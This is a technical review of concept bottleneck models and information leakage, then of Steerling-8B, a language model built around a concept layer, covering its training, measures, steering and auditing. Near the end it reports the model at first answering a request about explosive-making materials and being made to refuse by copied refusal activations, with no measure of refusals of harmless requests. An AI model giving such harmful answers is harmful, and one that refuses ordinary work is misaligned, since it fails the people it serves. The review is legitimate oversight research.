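*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the concept loss rewards a variable for containing its concept, but neither loss penalises it for containing anything else. A variable could in principle encode the entire image and still have a perfect concept loss, as long as the concept could be read from it. Limiting the layer to a few numbers doesn't help much, because a single continuous number can encode a lot of information.

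Their remedy is a third loss term. Each variable gets a target that depends only on its true concept, $t_j = 3$ for "yes" and $t_j = -3$ for "no". The network predicts a mean $\mu_j$, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and pays a penalty proportional to

$$\gamma \sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_j - t_j)^2$$

This is the β-VAE's penalty with a different reference distribution for each value of the concept. It pulls all birds with wings towards the same value, and the noise hides small differences that remain. Probabilities of 0.91 and 0.93 correspond to raw scores (logits) of 2.31 and 2.59. With that much noise, even the best head could tell ducks from hawks only about 55 percent of the time. The network could move the two means further apart, but that would increase the penalty.

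Almudévar and colleagues tested this on five image datasets, leaving some relevant factors off the concept list for each. They measured leakage as the percentage of uncertainty about the omitted factors that the concept layer removed beyond what the true concepts removed. The table compares a standard bottleneck model with the new model at its strictest setting.

| Images | Leakage, standard (%) | Leakage, new (%) | Accuracy, standard (%) | Accuracy, new (%) |
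|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

In the first two rows, the models had to name an object's shape from concepts that reveal little about it. The standard models were still almost perfectly accurate, so their bottleneck was passing through nearly all the shape information they needed. The new models' accuracy fell to roughly what the concepts justify.

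The layers of standard models also held information irrelevant to the task, such as the camera angle. The new penalty removed this irrelevant information completely. On photographs, however, it removed much less of the task-related leakage, and hardly any on CIFAR-10. Like any penalty, it also does not guarantee anything on unusual inputs.

### Hard concepts against soft ones

Rounding the concepts is a simpler remedy, and the architecture enforces it on every input. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested it on artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the label. Soft models, which don't round, still reached high accuracy, while hard models, which do, fell to about 50 percent, as they should when the concepts are uninformative.

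Hard concepts also give an overseer a complete record of what the head received, because its only input is the list of yes-or-no answers. If the network uses "has wings" to signal the species, it has to output "no" for some birds that do have wings, and a comparison with labelled examples will reveal the error. But the recorded concepts may still be meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the concepts in an odd-or-even task with random divisions of the images. With 100 of these meaningless concepts, a head reached 78 percent accuracy from the hard values and 92 percent from the soft scores. So high accuracy is poor evidence that the concepts on a long list are relevant, even when they are hard.

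Rounding removes leakage, but it also discards real uncertainty. A score of 0.6 for "bone spur" may only mean that the X-ray is unclear, which the head should take into account. One solution is to draw many sets of yes-or-no concepts according to their probabilities, run the head on each set and average the results. The scores then still influence the prediction, but only a little. Changing "has wings" from 0.91 to 0.93 can change the predicted probability of a species by at most two percentage points.

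*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) uses this averaging in a model that also learns which concepts occur together. The model sorts images into up to 200 unnamed types, such as all-black birds, and predicts the concepts for each type. When a user corrects one concept, the model updates the probabilities of the types and therefore of the other concepts. The table shows label accuracy in percent, without corrections.

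| Images | Concepts | Soft | Hard | Latent-class (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 112 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 72.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 143 | 69.6 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 892 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 40.0 |

With lists this long, hard concepts lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 points, and the latent-class model more than recovered that loss. Corrections also worked better with the latent-class model. After five, its accuracy on birds was 96.9 percent, compared with 76.8 percent for the ordinary hard model, though these corrections again use concepts that all birds of a species share.

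Park tested for leakage in two ways. He first shuffled the concept labels among the training images and retrained the model, so that the concepts no longer described the images and any accuracy above chance had to come from leakage. The latent-class model stayed at or near chance. He then gave the head of a normally trained model the true concept values, and its accuracy rose, as it should if the head uses the concepts' meanings. A model that takes its concepts from the continuous scores of an image-and-text network failed both tests. It was almost as accurate with shuffled labels as with the correct ones, and giving it the true concept values made it much less accurate.

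The ordinary hard model also passed the tests, so the yes-or-no concepts prevented leakage, not the latent classes. Park ran the tests only on the two CIFAR sets, where another network had generated the concept labels. Still, the results suggest that a hard bottleneck needn't lose much accuracy when its concept list covers the task.

### The case for allowing some leakage

Concept lists usually don't cover everything a task requires, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defends leakage on that basis. Labelling every example is expensive, and designers can't foresee every concept that will matter. If the input contains information about the label that the listed concepts lack, a model can be fully accurate only by getting that information some other way. Designers must then choose between an accurate model that leaks and a leak-free one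 that is often wrong. The leak-free model's explanations are also incomplete, because the concepts it cites don't fully determine the right answer. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore sees no reason to prefer it.

He defends only *benign* leakage, which he defines by two conditions. The leakage must supply the information that the listed concepts lack, and the information about each listed concept must stay in the part of the layer that an intervention changes. To encourage this, he adds a loss for predicting the label after every listed concept has been set to its true value.

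Espinosa Zarlenga's main example is a bird classifier with only 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled numbers beside them. It identified 73.3 percent of birds correctly, compared with 47.6 percent for an independent model with the same concepts. It predicted the concepts about as well as the independent model did, and its accuracy rose when a user corrected them. A similar model trained without the added loss hardly responded to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky and clean models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two clean models trained from different random starts.

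This disproves the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but it is less reassuring for an overseer. The five largest weights don't show how much the 500 unlabelled numbers contribute together, and the extra 26 points of accuracy suggest they contribute a lot. After several corrections, the leaky model was more accurate than the clean one was with all 22 concepts corrected, so unlisted information was still affecting its answers. An overseer could check whether a listed concept influenced a decision, but couldn't rule out that something unlisted did. If a patient's sex isn't on the list, for example, the concept layer can't show whether the diagnosis depended on it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can let a model rely on misleading patterns in its data, which he regards as a problem of neural networks in general, and that corrections may stop working when the data changes.

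His definition does suggest a better place for leakage. If the extra information sits in separate numbers, as an openly declared side channel, "has wings" can keep its meaning, and an overseer can remove the side channel to see how much the model depends on it. Koh and colleagues considered adding such a channel in 2020 but warned that it might also carry information about the listed concepts. Changing a concept would then change only one copy of that information. Espinosa Zarlenga's second condition is meant to exclude this, but he has no practical way to enforce it directly. He relies instead on training tending to find simple solutions, which he presents as a hypothesis. The problem is larger for a language model such as Steerling-8B, because no list of concepts can cover everything that people write about.

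## Steerling-8B: a language model built around a concept layer

The concept bottleneck classifiers had fewer than a thousand concepts each, usually with ready-made labels. Steerling-8B, an 8.4-billion-weight language model that the start-up Guide Labs released in February 2026, has 33,732 labelled concepts. Its concept layer is between the end of the transformer and the output scores, and also has room for unlabelled concepts and for anything that neither kind captures.

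Most of the evidence about the model comes from Madsen and colleagues, who built it. Their main claim is that the concept layer slightly reduces capability, and that this reduction doesn't grow as the model gets larger.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 blank positions, fills in the one it is most confident about, and repeats this until the block is full, so it doesn't write strictly from left to right. It learns to do this by restoring tokens hidden during training. The concept layer doesn't depend on this design, and the team also added it to small models that predict the next token in the usual way.

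### Labelling the training text

The team found no existing list of concepts that was broad enough, so it built an automated pipeline called Atlas. Atlas cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens for ordinary text and 256 for mathematics and code. The language model Mistral Small 3.1 wrote 10 to 15 tags, such as "anime" or "how-to", for each chunk. Atlas then sorted the 14 million different tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had Mistral name the rest, and merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,600 concepts. The team added around 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and eight for topics relevant to AI alignment.

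The team trained a smaller annotator on 2.3 million of these chunks, then used it to label the full training text, about 11 billion chunks or 1.5 trillion tokens. Each label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not which token it occurs at.

Mistral also graded how well the labels fitted the text, from 1 (absent) through 3 (moderately present) to 5 (central). Concepts that came from its own tags averaged 3.50, but those that the annotator predicted for new chunks averaged 2.94. People also graded small samples of the tags and concepts, and their grades were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's. These grades don't measure how many concepts the annotator missed.

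A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so the team also tested whether people recognised the concepts. For each concept $c$, they listed the words $w$ with the highest *lift*, $P(w \mid c)/P(w)$, which measures how much more common a word is in chunks with that label than in text generally. Nine people saw only the word lists for 100 concepts and tried to name each concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of responses and incoherent words in 17 percent. The rest were borderline.

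Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. Names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the team chose them. The comparison favours Atlas, because Mistral was given many of the underlying tags and the people who wrote names were given only the word lists. Still, the names clearly describe something that people can recognise. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the study tests the naming method rather than every concept. It also doesn't test whether the annotator attached the names to the right passages.

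### Splitting the hidden state

For each token, the transformer produces a final hidden state $h$ of 4,096 numbers. One small network converts $h$ into an activation between 0 and 1 for each labelled concept. Another does the same for 101,196 unlabelled concepts, three for every labelled one. Each concept also has its own learned vector, $K_i$ if it is labelled and $U_j$ if it isn't. The layer multiplies these vectors by the activations $k_i$ and $u_j$ and adds them up:

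$$\hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$$

The last part, $\varepsilon$, is the leftover, which is a side channel. In the finished model, only the 32 strongest labelled and 128 strongest unlabelled concepts contribute at each token.

The output layer receives the sum of the three parts. If $W_y$ is its vector for token $y$, that token's score splits exactly:

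$$\ell_y = \hat k \cdot W_y + \hat u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. The contribution of labelled concept $i$, for example, is $k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y)$.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, $h = (3, 2)$, and the vector for the token "goal" is (2, 1). There are two labelled concepts, "football" with the vector (2, 0) and "law" with the vector (0, 2). There is also one unlabelled concept with the vector (1, 1) and an activation of 0.8. The text is about football, so the correct activations are 0.9 for "football" and 0.1 for "law". The table also shows the result if the network swaps these two activations.

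| Part | Vector, correct | Score for "goal" | Vector, swapped | Score for "goal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled concepts | (1.8, 0.2) | 3.8 | (0.2, 1.8) | 2.2 |
| Unlabelled concept | (0.8, 0.8) | 2.4 | (0.8, 0.8) | 2.4 |
| Leftover | (0.4, 1.0) | 1.8 | (2.0, −0.6) | 3.4 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 8.0 | (3, 2) | 8.0 |

The model is equally likely to write "goal" in both cases, because the leftover makes up for the mistake. An ordinary output layer with no concepts would also give a score of 8.

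In the real model, too, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state, because the leftover is whatever the concepts miss. A diagram of the model in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) has one step that removes the concept information from the hidden state and another that adds it back. The parts would add up just as exactly if the concept vectors were random. As with PRISM's prototypes, only training can make the network put anything useful in the readable part.

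Madsen and colleagues also write that the layer avoids superposition, because each concept has its own vector. But the 33,732 labelled concept vectors can't all be perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions. The vectors for the 101,196 unlabelled concepts are far more crowded, because the team builds them all from the same 256 directions to save memory. These concepts can therefore reproduce only a 256-dimensional part of the hidden state, and the labelled concepts or the leftover must supply the rest.

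The concept layer applies only to the final hidden state. The 32 transformer layers that compute that state have no prescribed code, and Madsen and colleagues call Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model".

### The four losses

Training minimises the sum of four equally weighted losses. The first is the usual language-modelling loss, which measures how well the model restores the hidden tokens.

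The second, the concept loss, compares the activations with Atlas's labels. Those labels apply to whole chunks, so the program first calculates the probability that concept $c$ appears at one or more of a chunk's hidden tokens $t$:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t} (1 - k_{c,t})$$

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at three tokens, the result is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 \approx 0.93$. One strong activation is enough to bring the result close to 1, so the model can activate the concept at any token in the chunk. The loss treats any concept without a label as absent, so it penalises the model for activating a concept that the annotator missed.

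The third loss trains the unlabelled concepts to reproduce everything in the hidden state that the true labels don't account for:

$$\left\| \hat u - (h - \hat k_{\text{true}}) \right\|^2$$

Here $\hat k_{\text{true}}$ is the labelled part calculated from Atlas's labels. If the unlabelled concepts did this perfectly and the model predicted every label correctly, the leftover would be zero. The fourth loss penalises correlation between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ so that the unlabelled concepts don't repeat what the labelled ones contain, though it detects only linear relationships.

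The last two losses adjust only the unlabelled concepts, and the language-modelling loss doesn't adjust those concepts. These concepts learn to describe whatever hidden states the transformer produces, much like the features of a sparse autoencoder, except that they form during the model's training instead of afterwards.

The team further constrained the leftover with dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training. The dropout rate was 10 percent during the main training run on 1.2 trillion tokens and 30 percent in a second stage on another 150 billion. The second stage also penalised correlation between the leftover and the labelled part.

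The final concept loss was 0.002, but this is weak evidence of how well the model detects concepts. The loss is an average over all 33,732 concepts, and nearly all of them are absent from any given chunk. In the team's tests, the annotator assigned about eight concepts per chunk. A model that gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text, would have a loss of about 0.0022.

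*Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' post announcing the model, gives a more informative figure. A labelled concept had a higher activation than an absent one in 96.2 percent of comparisons. That is far better than chance, but each chunk has more than 33,000 absent concepts. If the other 3.8 percent of comparisons are spread evenly across chunks, over a thousand absent concepts would outrank a typical labelled one.

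### Feeding in the true labels

If the output layer always received the model's own activations during training, the language-modelling loss would encourage leakage. Koh and colleagues' independent training avoids this by training the later layers only on the true concepts. But a language model has no true labels when it is in use, and training only on true labels would not prepare it to work from its own predictions.

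The team compromised by gradually shifting from Atlas's labels to the model's own predictions. At first, the output layer always received the labelled part calculated from Atlas's labels. By halfway through the main run, it received that version half the time and the model's own predictions the other half. The share of Atlas's labels fell to zero during the second stage.

The team tested the schedule on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using a measure called *known concept alignment*. For each concept, they listed the tokens whose scores its vector raises most, and a language model rated how well those tokens matched the concept's name on a scale from 1 to 5. The rating was about 3.7 when the share of true labels was kept at 50 percent and about 2.6 when it was allowed to fall to zero. Capability was the same either way. Steerling-8B scored 3.77 after the second stage.

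True labels therefore seem to help a concept's vector match its name. But this measure covers a concept's effect on the output, while leakage depends on when and how strongly the concept is active. None of the four interpretability measures the team tracked tests for leakage. A direct test would be to round the activations to fixed values and measure how much worse the predictions become, as Parisini and colleagues did with classifiers.

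There are two other reasons to doubt that the schedule prevents leakage. First, the protection ends before training does, and the activations are continuous, so the loss can reward extra information in them during the second stage. Second, if the program recalculates the leftover after putting in the true labels, the leftover cancels the change, as in the football example. The true labels would then affect the prediction only where dropout had removed part of the leftover.

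### Training without the leftover

Removing the leftover would force everything through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried this with the 1.5-billion-weight model. The loss was higher than with the leftover from the start and stayed higher. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage, accuracy levelled off at around 31 percent, compared with 36 percent with the leftover. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the model lost nearly half its advantage over guessing. The team considered this drop in performance too large and kept the leftover.

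In an earlier account of the design, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described a concept layer with no leftover, so every prediction had to go through concepts. They reported that the accuracy curves of models with and without this layer "almost overlap". This is hard to reconcile with the later result, although the two comparisons used different models and tests. The later experiment tests the leftover more directly because it changed only the leftover.

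The February announcement also reports that removing the leftover from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is consistent with the experiment on the smaller model, because dropout had prepared Steerling-8B to work with parts of the leftover missing, while the smaller model had to learn everything without it.

The leftover may also matter mostly because it gives the training signal a path to the transformer. When the unlabelled part comes from the model's own predictions, the language-modelling loss can't adjust the transformer through that part. Without a leftover, the loss could adjust the transformer only through the labelled concepts. If this is the main reason for the five-point gap, a better training method might close the gap, and the gap wouldn't measure how much the concepts fail to express.

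### What "concept contribution" counts

To measure how much the model relies on its concepts, the team calculates their share of each output score:

$$\text{concept contribution} = \frac{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y|}{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

In the football example, this is $(3.8 + 2.4)/8$, or 78 percent. It falls to 58 percent if the two activations are swapped. Steerling-8B averaged 87.6 percent after the second stage, and Guide Labs presented a similar figure ("over 84%") as evidence that the model doesn't rely mainly on a side channel.

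The biggest problem with this measure is that it counts unlabelled concepts as concepts. In the football example, labelled concepts account for only 48 percent. The unlabelled ones have no names until someone looks at which tokens they make more likely. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some clear cases found this way, including British spelling, "you" in six languages and broken Unicode characters. But most unlabelled concepts scored around 0.20 to 0.30 for coherence, as calculated from the model's vectors, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for labelled ones. Naming the unlabelled concepts is post-hoc interpretation, with the same uncertainties as naming the features of a sparse autoencoder.

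The third loss also trains the unlabelled concepts to capture whatever the labels miss, so these concepts can raise the concept contribution without making the model easier to understand. One test in the 1.5-billion-weight model increased their capacity by giving each one an unrestricted vector instead of building them all from 256 directions. This raised the concept contribution from about 0.80 to 0.90 without affecting known concept alignment.

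The only outside estimate of the labelled share is informal. Morishige (2026), in *Can You See What's Inside?*, ran the model on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language". Labelled concepts accounted for 7 to 18 percent at each token, and unlabelled concepts for most of the rest. One sentence can't establish an average, but the result suggests that the 0.876 may come largely from unlabelled concepts.

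The formula has two further weaknesses. Because it ignores signs, contributions that cancel out still count. If the labelled part adds 5 to a score, the unlabelled part subtracts 5 and the leftover adds 1, the concept contribution is 91 percent, although the net score comes entirely from the leftover. The formula also considers one token's score at a time, while the choice of token depends on differences between scores. Suppose the concepts add 10 to the scores of both "guilty" and "innocent", and the leftover adds 1 to "guilty" alone. The concept contribution for "guilty" is 91 percent, but only the leftover makes "guilty" more likely than "innocent".

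A more informative test would remove each part in turn and measure how much the loss rises, as Ley and colleagues did for PRISM. Removing the unlabelled concepts and the leftover together would show how much of the model's ability depends on the labelled concepts.

### How the cost changes with scale

To estimate how much the concept layer worsens performance, Madsen and colleagues trained next-token and diffusion models of about 10 million to 5 billion weights, with and without the layer. For several compute budgets $C$, they estimated the lowest loss any model size could reach, then fitted a curve of the form $aC^{-b}$ to those losses. A larger $b$ means the loss falls faster as compute increases.

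| Models | $b$ | Fall in loss from 10 times the compute (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.060 | 13 |
| Next-token with concepts | 0.070 | 15 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 11 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.072 | 15 |

The team believes the curve overstates how fast the models with concepts improve with size, and doesn't take it as evidence that they would eventually overtake the others. These models all use the same concept list, so the concept layer accounts for 89 percent of the weights in the smallest model but only 4 percent in Steerling-8B. The smallest models can't make good use of so many concepts, which raises their loss and makes the curve too steep.

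The team concludes that the layer imposes a small, fixed penalty. The results support the weaker claim that the penalty shows no sign of growing. If the slopes differ, the gap isn't constant, and the distortion at small sizes makes it hard to estimate the gap at large ones. The sweep also covers a narrower range of budgets than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The budgets span a factor of 31 for models with concepts and 17 for models without, and the two ranges overlap by only a factor of 10. The layer's small share of the weights at large sizes also depends on the concept list staying the same length, but the team hopes to expand it to millions of concepts.

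The team then used the small diffusion models with concepts to predict the loss of Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the sweep. The predicted loss was 2.61 nats and the actual loss was 2.72. The forecast was fairly accurate, with an error of 0.11 nats compared with 0.47 for a simpler straight-line fit. This error doesn't measure how much the concept layer increased the loss. Estimating that would require the loss of a similar model without the layer.

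All four interpretability measures improved with compute in the small models. Steerling-8B did slightly worse than the trend predicted on two of them, with a concept contribution of 0.876 instead of 0.915 and a known concept alignment of 3.77 instead of 3.87. Longer training didn't always help. The correlation between labelled and unlabelled concepts rose sharply in the last third of the main run. The second stage reduced it, but later training to follow instructions pushed it above its earlier level.

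### Benchmarks without a matching model

The team compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. The last column leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Training compute | Average (%) | Average without GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
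| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B beats the two weakest models only because of GSM8K, where it scored 44.4 percent and they scored 13.1 and 17.4. The training text probably explains that result more than the architecture does. In a trial before the second stage, training on 10 billion tokens of math-heavy text raised the model's GSM8K score from 14 to 44 percent.

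These comparisons can't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because Guide Labs has no 8-billion-weight model trained on the same text without it. Steerling-8B had less compute than all six models, and a mistake in its main training run also hurt its performance, so the layer looks more harmful than it is. During that run, the training program gradually hid more of the text until about 80 percent of the tokens were blank. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. It rose from 30 to 46 percent in the second stage, after the team returned to hiding tokens at a uniform range of rates.

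LLaDA is the closest match to Steerling-8B, since it is also a diffusion model with 8 billion weights. It scored 10 points higher with about twice the compute. After both models had been trained to follow instructions, the gap was 21 points on a different set of six benchmarks (54.7 percent for LLaDA and 33.6 for Steerling-8B). Differences in compute, training text and the concept layer could all have contributed. Isolating the layer's effect would take pairs of models that differ only in the layer, and Guide Labs has trained such pairs only at smaller sizes.

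## What Steerling-8B's concept layer lets an auditor see and change

Guide Labs accepted some loss of capability in return for a layer that people can read and edit, but at the end of the main training run the editing did not work well. When Madsen and colleagues tried to make the model write about chosen concepts by adding the concepts' vectors to its hidden states, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, whatever the strength of the added vector. The team describes this as a failure on less frequent concepts. The labelled and unlabelled parts of the layer had also begun to carry overlapping information, so suppressing a labelled concept might leave a copy of it among the unlabelled ones.

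### Steering before the repair

*Steering* means pushing a model towards or away from a concept while it writes, without changing its weights or its prompt. To steer Steerling-8B towards concept $c$, the program scales the concept's vector to length 1, which gives $e_c$, and adds a multiple of it to the hidden state at every position that is still blank:

$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma\, e_c$$

The program repeats this at every transformer layer, starting from a chosen layer, so the push builds up before it reaches the concept layer. The team sets $\gamma$ separately for each concept because some concept vectors line up more closely with the output layer's token vectors and would otherwise have a larger effect.

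The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens while the team steered it towards each of 72 random concepts. Mistral Small 3.1 rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The summary score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low. Steering scored 1.020, while putting the concept's name and description in the prompt instead scored 1.156.

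Madsen and colleagues think the model failed to respond sensibly to injected vectors because it had never received one in training. They attribute the overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts to the heavy hiding of text late in the run and the falling share of Atlas's labels.

### Training the model to respond

The repair came early in the second training stage, in four short phases. Each phase used the same 400 million tokens of text, with labels on individual tokens instead of whole chunks. The program injected a concept's vector at the tokens that carried its label and added two losses:

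$$L_{\text{respond}} = -\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t \in I} \log k_{c,t}, \qquad L_{\text{express}} = -\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t \in I} \log \sum_{y \in T_c} p_t(y)$$

Here $I$ is the set of tokens that received the injection, and $k_{c,t}$ is the concept's activation at token $t$. The first loss pushes that activation towards 1. It is 4.6 for an activation of 0.01 and 0.1 for an activation of 0.9. In the second loss, $T_c$ is a list of words that are unusually common in text about the concept, and $p_t(y)$ is the probability the model gives to word $y$. This loss is lower when the model is more likely to write one of those words.

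The rest of the second stage constrained the leftover more strongly and limited each prediction to 160 concepts. The table includes a smaller, 10-billion-token experiment that isolates the effect of the steering phases.

| Model | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of main run | None | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| End of main run | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
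| End of main run | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| 10 billion more tokens, no steering phases | Steering | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| 10 billion more tokens, with steering phases | Steering | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| End of second stage | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The steering phases helped and left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged. But further training without them had already raised the steering score from 1.020 to 1.088, and the steering phases mostly improved fluency rather than making the concept more present. The finished model scored lower than the one in the small experiment. Some of the effect may have faded, since most of the 150 billion tokens came after the steering phases. The two runs also used different text, which may have contributed. With 72 concepts and a three-point scale, differences of a few hundredths could easily be chance. Madsen and colleagues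 report that a single injection now activates the target concept, but they give no new figure for the third that had failed.

Taking the harmonic mean of two averages can also overstate a model's performance. If half the continuations scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half the reverse, both averages and the summary score would be 1, even though every continuation scored 0 on one measure. When the harmonic mean was calculated for each continuation and then averaged, the finished model scored 0.963, up from 0.843.

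The final 1.148 is close to the 1.156 for prompting, but the team measured prompting only on the earlier model. The second stage improved the model's general ability, so prompting might also work better on the final model. Steering often falls short of prompting. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) cites Wu and colleagues, whose test Madsen and colleagues adapted, for the same finding on complex concepts.

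*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a larger test, with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. The balance between concept score and quality was different in this test. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. The harmonic mean of the two scores with steering was 0.997. The test did not compare steering with prompting.

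These scores give an auditor evidence that steering works, but weaker evidence that the model uses the concept when nobody is steering it. The injection goes into the transformer layers, and the two losses trained the model to respond to it by activating the concept and writing the right words. A model could learn that response and still rely on something else when it isn't being steered.

### Reading a passage

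An auditor can get three lists for any passage that Steerling-8B writes. One ranks the words of the prompt by their influence on the passage, measured against a blank token, which the model learned to treat as missing information. Another ranks concepts by their total contribution to the scores of the tokens in the passage. The third contains training passages that resemble the output.

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), an outside team used the concept list to examine how the model's answers to health questions, such as "I have a headache and feel tired", changed when examples of action-oriented answers were added to the prompt. As the answers became more overconfident, the concepts whose contributions shifted most were broad ones about procedures and general reasoning, not medical ones. An auditor who looked only at medical concepts would have missed this.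 To learn whether the broad concepts caused the overconfidence, the auditor would have to suppress them and see whether it went away.

Three-quarters of the layer's concepts have no label, and Guide Labs names them from the tokens they make more likely. One such concept separates spelled-out numbers from digits. A language model rated the concepts from 0 to 10 for crispness and usefulness. Labelled and unlabelled concepts scored about the same, with most getting 7 to 8 for crispness and 5 to 7 for usefulness.

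Those ratings cover only lists of words, so they don't show which passages activate a concept or whether removing it changes the output as its name would suggest. Guide Labs also plotted the vectors on a two-dimensional map. Labelled and unlabelled concepts fell into separate regions, which Guide Labs took as a sign that the two kinds differ in structure. The separation may come from the design, since the model builds every unlabelled vector from the same 256 directions.

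### Suppressing harmful output

Removing a concept is harder than adding one. The obvious method is to subtract the concept's vector, but this raises the scores of tokens that point the opposite way. When Madsen and colleagues suppressed "academic and commercial publishing" like this, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They therefore combine a negative push in the transformer layers with a one-sided change to each token's score:

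$$\ell_v \leftarrow \ell_v - s \cdot \max(0,\; e_c \cdot W_v)$$

Here $W_v$ is the output layer's vector for token $v$, and $s$ sets the strength. Tokens that the concept favours become less likely, and the others keep their scores. This part of the method works much like a weighted list of banned words, so by itself it doesn't change how the model handles the topic internally.

Nguyen describes a more direct method, which removes the concept's contribution at the concept layer. In his example, a tenant asks how to recover a deposit while the concept "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" is suppressed. This is a single prompt, and he did not score suppression across many.

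Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) presents the most ambitious use of the layer, a two-step audit. The auditor first identifies the concepts and training documents behind a harmful output, then suppresses those concepts. The post illustrates the tracing step only with selected examples, which deal mainly with documents. It says that the method finds "the specific training documents that shaped" an output. Madsen and colleagues say more cautiously that the method measures similarity, not causation. A small network translates the model's internal vector into the format of a separate text-comparison model, and the program then searches 11 billion stored passages for the nearest ones, so it always returns something. The documents shown beside a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational include a lesson on counterexamples, but also a post called "Changing culture through language".

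The post's example of a repair does not follow the two steps either. The model at first gave a list when asked which household materials could make an explosive device. The company then copied the pattern of concept activations from the sentence "I cannot help with that", and the model refused. This shows that the concept activations can control the output, but not that anyone had found the cause of the harmful answer, because the copied pattern would be the same whatever the cause.

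Guide Labs measured the overall effect on prompts about weapons, self-harm, manipulation and similar subjects. Combining suppression with copied refusals cut the share of prompts that produced harmful answers from 80 to 29 percent. The company reports that this beat fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples, but the fine-tuned model was a version of LLaMA, so the difference may be partly due to the model. In its post, Guide Labs doesn't give the number of prompts or separate results for suppression and copied refusals. It also doesn't report how often the treated model refused harmless requests, which matters because a model that refused everything would produce no harmful answers.

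*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study that included Steerling-8B, reports that mechanistic methods could not correct language models' errors, even where the internal representations were nearly perfect.

### The 500-concept test

Barbiero and colleagues tested how many of the labelled concepts a prediction depends on. They work outside Guide Labs, though Madsen and colleagues thank Barbiero for comments on their paper. The test, which leaves out the unlabelled concepts, uses gradients to find the directions in which the final hidden state moves when its input changes slightly. It then measures how far the $K$ most active labelled concepts account for those directions. The score runs from 0, if these concepts account for all of the directions, to 1, if they account for none.

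The score fell below 0.1 at about 500 concepts, or 1.5 percent of the labelled ones. By the same measure, the written reasoning of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, scored above 0.8, so the model's predictions were largely independent of that reasoning. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that labelled concepts carry much of Steerling-8B's computation.

Five hundred concepts are still too many for a person to check, so the researchers also switched off all but the 16 most active. The score then followed $\sqrt{1 - K/16}$ exactly, reaching zero at $K = 16$, which confirmed that the prediction now depended only on those 16. Switching off the others made the model's predictions worse, and the researchers don't recommend using it this way.

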